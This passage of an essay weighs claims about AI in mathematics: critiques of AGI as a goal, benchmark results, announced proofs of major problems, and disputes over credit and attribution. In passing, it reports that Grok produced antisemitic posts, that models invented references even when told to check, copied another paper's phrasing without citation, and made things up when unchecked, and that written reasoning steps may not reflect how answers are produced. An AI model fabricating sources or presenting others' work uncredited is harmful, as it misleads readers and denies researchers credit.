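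Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure "universal intelligence" by an agent's success across all computable environments, with more weight given to simpler ones. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to presuming that such a measure is value-neutral, because any account of intelligence involves a judgement about which abilities are desirable. A defender could reply that a measure can be neutral even if the decision to build something that scores well on it is not. The levels that Morris and colleagues propose make those decisions explicit, because a standard can tie each level to specific risks.

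In a "goal lottery", money, fashion and luck promote a goal that has little merit. The group's examples include the pursuit of top benchmark scores and the decades in which researchers neglected deep learning. François Chollet, who also treats AGI as a goal, has tried to make current research less uniform with ARC, a set of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines. The group doubts that this will help, because ARC has become another benchmark on which researchers pursue top scores. The neglect of deep learning is a good argument for funding many approaches, but researchers can take many approaches to a single goal.

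"Generality debt" is the problem that calling a system general lets its makers put off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, from the variety of tasks to whether the results surprise people. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig used a more definite meaning in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), arguing that leading models were already general in the range of topics, tasks and languages they could handle. If they are right, "general" can have a clear meaning, but AGI is no longer much use as a distant goal.

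**Normalized Exclusion.** A few companies with enormous computing power set the goals, while affected communities and other disciplines have little say. A year later, Ringer made a similar point about mathematics in a post calling on AI researchers to respect mathematical culture. Morris and colleagues agree that economic value is not the only kind that matters, but a better definition of AGI would not give universities more computing power.

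The paper recommends that researchers state their goals specifically, pursue many goals in many ways, and include more people and disciplines in choosing them. It presents the opposing view that better definitions could rescue AGI as a goal, and concedes that it cannot rule this out. Its main reply is that people usually want AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, and that unifying the field this way conflicts with having many goals. It adds that people now attach so many hopes and fears to the term "AGI" that careful definitions will not stop the hype.

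For anyone who still wants one overarching goal, the group suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal is at least as vague as AGI, and people disagree about it just as much, so including it weakens the case for specific goals.

### Grok and Gemini

Ringer's own public remarks about reasoning are narrower. In July 2025, they spoke to several news outlets after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced antisemitic posts. *xAI will "Stick a band aid" on Grok chatbot* (2025), from the Siebel School at Ringer's university, collects the quotations. Ringer suggested that people were expecting opinions from "a reasoning model that cannot respond with opinions". If asked whether it supported Israel or Palestine, they suggested, Grok might take this as a question about whom xAI's leadership supports. They also said that editing the chatbot's instructions might improve its behaviour a little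 but would not fix all its problems.

The explanation was a conjecture, since xAI had not published a technical account. Under this explanation, the model has no opinions, but it might still reason. Reading the steps a model writes before its answer might not show whether it reasons. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a model that sometimes produced invalid steps and still reached the correct solution. It also describes a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots worked in place of readable reasoning. William Merrill, who worked on that experiment, told the magazine that the written steps are not guaranteed to mean anything.

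Ringer also gives models credit, as in the March 2026 post about the faulty axiom that Gemini 3 Pro found. Ringer already knew about the error, so they could tell that the model had found a real problem. The test is closely related to a question Ringer asks on their website about how machine learning could help people specify what they want to prove. However, one known error is a small test, and it doesn't show how often the model raises false alarms. If most of Gemini's other reports were wrong, checking them could take longer than reading the axioms by hand. Ringer said they would investigate.

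## The case for the strong claims, and where it conflicts with Ringer's

People who make strong claims for AI in mathematics answer the charge of hype by saying that models now do research mathematics, so a company that claims this is reporting a fact. Some of them started as doubters. In *Transformation*, a Quanta Magazine column, Kakaes recalls expecting to find a few niche uses when starting to report on AI and mathematics in autumn 2025. Within months, Kakaes had concluded that fundamental change was coming.

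Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes an experiment by Ernest Ryu, an optimization theorist at UCLA. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov had proposed a faster way to find the lowest point of a function. Each step depends on the steps before it, which speeds up the descent but might make it overshoot forever, and nobody had proved that it always settles. ChatGPT kept giving Ryu wrong proofs with correct pieces in them. Ryu kept the correct pieces, fed them back, and had a proof of a simpler case after about 12 hours of work. The full proof followed a few days later. Cobblestone, the tool Ringer helped develop, follows much the same process, with Coq in Ryu's place.

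Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal (perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics) in July 2026, goes further in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, and expects AI to be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do" very soon. Tsimerman says doubters first claimed that a machine that could talk would never do mathematics, and later that a machine that could solve contest problems would never do research.

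Ryu and Tsimerman have both since joined OpenAI, so a sceptic may discount them. People who also criticize the companies are harder to discount. Joshua Grochow, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, told Coda Story that the companies use mathematics to suggest they can solve everything, but also that the models "are legitimately able to produce real math". Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was in a dispute with OpenAI over credit, wrote that what frontier models can now do was a "far bigger story" than the dispute, Scientific American reported.

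### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

At the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, several models solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, reports that OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours each, without internet access or a calculator. A year earlier, AlphaProof had trained for days on each problem. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* objected that models often write many solutions and submit the one they grade highest. The Olympiad's president said the organizers could not validate the companies' methods. OpenAI also announced its score before the date the organizers had requested.

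Olympiad problems have known answers. The First Proof project set out to test AI systems on research mathematics instead. Its first round, in February 2026, had ten unpublished problems. AI systems solved more than half of them, but the organizers did not officially grade the entries and could not rule out human help.

They fixed both faults in the second round, whose results came out on 10 June. Ten researchers each supplied a problem they had solved but not published. The organizers ran the systems themselves, with no human help, and 30 mathematicians judged the answers by the standard journals use for accepting a paper with minor revisions. Only publicly available models could enter, which excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. OpenAI was the only large company to take part.

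A system from ETH Zurich did best, solving six or seven of the ten, depending on how strictly one reads the standard. It used ChatGPT, with a "council" of other models to consult when it got stuck. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro alone solved four or five, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. Some wrong answers cost almost $1,000 in fees.

The test is better evidence of what public models could do unaided in June than of how they compared with a mathematician. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, interprets the result as a win for people. But the human score was ten out of ten by design, because the organizers chose only problems that somebody had already solved, and each author had to solve only one, in their own field.

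Unreleased models were already doing more. In May, one from OpenAI disproved Paul Erdős's roughly 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, showed that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, a consistent way of labelling its points with complex numbers. Mathematicians had been trying since 1947 to find one or prove that none exists.

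That same month, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* correctly reported that Claude's new result on a related question had not brought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis any closer. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis.

### New mathematics of the first rank

If a result's rank depends on how hard and important the problem was, the labs are right, because the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. This doesn't count against Ringer, whose complaints concern how companies describe results and what people infer from them. Ringer was not among the sceptics who wrongly predicted that AI would never do research mathematics.

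Originality is harder to judge. One of ten results OpenAI announced in August was an example of a group that is not sofic, meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate it in a particular way. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned until a closer reading showed that the key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary". In First Proof's second round, the problems that no system solved tended to be further from the published literature. Johannes Schmitt of the ETH team said that in some cases the systems had lacked one more unexpected idea.

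Much of human mathematics also combines known ideas in new ways, so this is a weak reason to deny credit to a model. The six-sphere result is a good counterexample to the view that models only reassemble what they have read, because an influential 1996 paper, which mathematicians now think is wrong, claimed that no such structure could exist. Phillip Engel, who wrote a clearer account of the new argument, told Kakaes that without AI "maybe we all would have died not knowing the answer."

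The remaining doubt is whether models can build theories, meaning invent definitions and frameworks that organize a whole subject. Several mathematicians told Understanding AI that models would not be good at this. Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI replied that people tend to judge current abilities and ignore the trend, but he also thought the evidence that summer was consistent with either outcome. The question will be settled if a model introduces a concept that mathematicians then use on their own problems. The Riemann proof may already contain such a concept, but nobody could tell when the proof appeared because nobody had understood the argument.

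### Whether success shows reasoning

Reasoning can mean drawing valid conclusions from premises to learn something new, and the models do reason in that sense. The small networks that Ringer and their co-authors trained to add one to a number could score almost perfectly with a wrong rule, because the rule failed only on rare inputs. Lean, by contrast, rejects a proof with even one invalid step. A model also could not have copied a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed.

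"Reasoning" can also refer to the process inside the model, including whether it applies a general rule or a patchwork of shortcuts, and whether the steps it writes down are the ones that produce its answer. A finished proof is poor evidence about this process, because the checker removes the bad guesses and what remains looks equally rigorous however many attempts the system made. Schmitt told Quanta Magazine that models make many basic errors alongside subtle, original and correct ideas, a mixture hardly ever seen in a trained person. In First Proof, models invented references even when instructed to check. Both observations suggest that models reason differently from people and that success on a hard problem is an unreliable guide to performance on an easy one, though neither shows that models don't reason.

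It is also unclear whether the reasoning is done by individual models or by the group. According to Scientific American, a basic model given an unsolved problem tends to call it too hard or make something up, until other models check its work and push it to continue. About 10,000 agents worked on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof is clearly an achievement for the group, but it doesn't show that any one agent could have planned it.

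The companies' best evidence for a broader claim is that some of these models are general-purpose. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told The Washington Post (2026) that a general model, not fine-tuned for mathematics, produced the Erdős solution without human input. That counts against the idea that success in mathematics reflects only a narrow skill. It doesn't support the further claim, which Grochow attributes to the companies' publicity, that solving mathematics leads to solving everything. Mathematics has a checker that can reject almost every bad answer, but most human work has no comparable check.

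The labs are right about the ordinary meaning of "reasoning", but Ringer's caution still applies to claims about how models work or about general intelligence. Researchers could settle more of the dispute by repeating the recursion experiments on the models that now prove theorems, changing the inputs or internal signals and predicting which answers will become wrong. They would also need records of the models' failures. Terence Tao of UCLA, one of the best-known advocates of AI in mathematics, told Quanta Magazine early in 2026 that the models' successes were scattered among "a big sea of unreported failures".

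### Who did what

Here the record favours Ringer's side. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) explains that the model had found existing answers on the internet. Weil deleted the post. The Erdős result of May 2026 was new, but the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that very similar ideas in the literature had gone uncredited. Wood added that it would be "professional malpractice" for a person who knew of those ideas not to credit them.

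The ten results of August drew a sharper complaint. OpenAI's press release said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". One result improved the best estimate of how densely balls can pack in 1,000 or more dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said the proof used an argument that he and a collaborator had published in 2016, but presented it as original. He called this "completely systematic" and said it pointed to research misconduct. Fournier-Facio was more generous and said OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute ideas in the paper, while a "big PR machine" tried to sound impressive.

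OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. It also corrected the press release, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. The correction is good evidence that the press release was wrong about earlier progress, but not that anyone meant to deceive.

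Publicity departments are part of the problem, but the models also leave out sources. In First Proof's second round, several systems solved one problem by adapting an older paper. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, told Castelvecchi that some solutions copied phrases from that paper line by line without citing it. A company that publishes a model's proof therefore has to search the literature itself.

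#### Navier–Stokes

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning that a fluid's speed becomes infinite. The night before, Buckmaster had posted that they and Alpöge had proved a blowup for the related Euler equations. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress during the previous week and then used the same method on Navier–Stokes. Bubeck denied that the pair's work had influenced OpenAI, and said its model had solved the Euler problem independently, using a different method. But Bubeck agreed that the Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method, and said it dated from the weekend, which was after Buckmaster says the news had reached OpenAI. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports both accounts.

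Similar methods don't prove copying, because both sides drew on an approach called forcing that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed earlier. Bubeck's most specific denial was that OpenAI had not used the pair's "prompt or proofs" to prompt its models. That leaves open a smaller possibility, since a rival can learn which problem is worth assigning 10,000 agents to just by hearing that an approach works. Dated records of when OpenAI chose the problem, what it told the agents and when they first tried forcing would largely settle the matter. TNW, a technology news site, found no independent account of the private conversations, and noted that a researcher who uses a lab's tools on unpublished work has to take the lab's word that it won't benefit.

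#### Yang–Mills

A second case doesn't depend on guesses about private conversations. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In the same assessment, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues said that the earlier human work behind it had not received proper credit.

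Some announcements divide credit more frankly. Alpöge described guiding the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", but outsiders cannot check that account without the working records.

Mathematicians have also tried to write down what they want from the companies. The Leiden Declaration, which grew out of a conference in September 2025, lists values of mathematical research to preserve and the threats to each, and makes recommendations to individual mathematicians, their organizations, policymakers and AI companies. Ringer's call in March 2026 for AI researchers to respect mathematical culture is part of the same effort. Ringer's remarks on culture and credit date from March and June, before the disputes over the ten results, Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills, so they don't show whether the autumn's results changed Ringer's mind.

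### What the computer checked

For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement checked in Lean is the one that was announced. Cornelißen reports that eight days before the proof's release, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI proof in Lean: whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered yes to all four. For the third, they put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. This is the strongest case for the labs because people outside the company had set the target in advance.

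OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, but the short version of the result, that the equations blow up, doesn't mention the force. The official prize problem allows such a force in a disproof, so the result does answer the question as written. Many people, though, would take the short version to mean a fluid with no outside force, a case Buckmaster and Alpöge settled only in November. TNW's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* judged that the published papers made a narrower claim than the announcement had. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

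In the six-sphere case, the gap was between two proofs of the same claim. Alpöge's paper was nearly 100 pages long, and Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford, called it "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Boris Alexeev of OpenAI then proved a version of the statement formally in Lean, but this did not confirm the paper's own proof. Abouzaid said the formal proof made mathematicians confident that the statement was correct, but they had only begun to work out how it related to Alpöge's.

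A company could prevent most of these misunderstandings by publishing the exact formal statement on the day of the announcement, along with a plain-language translation by someone outside the company.
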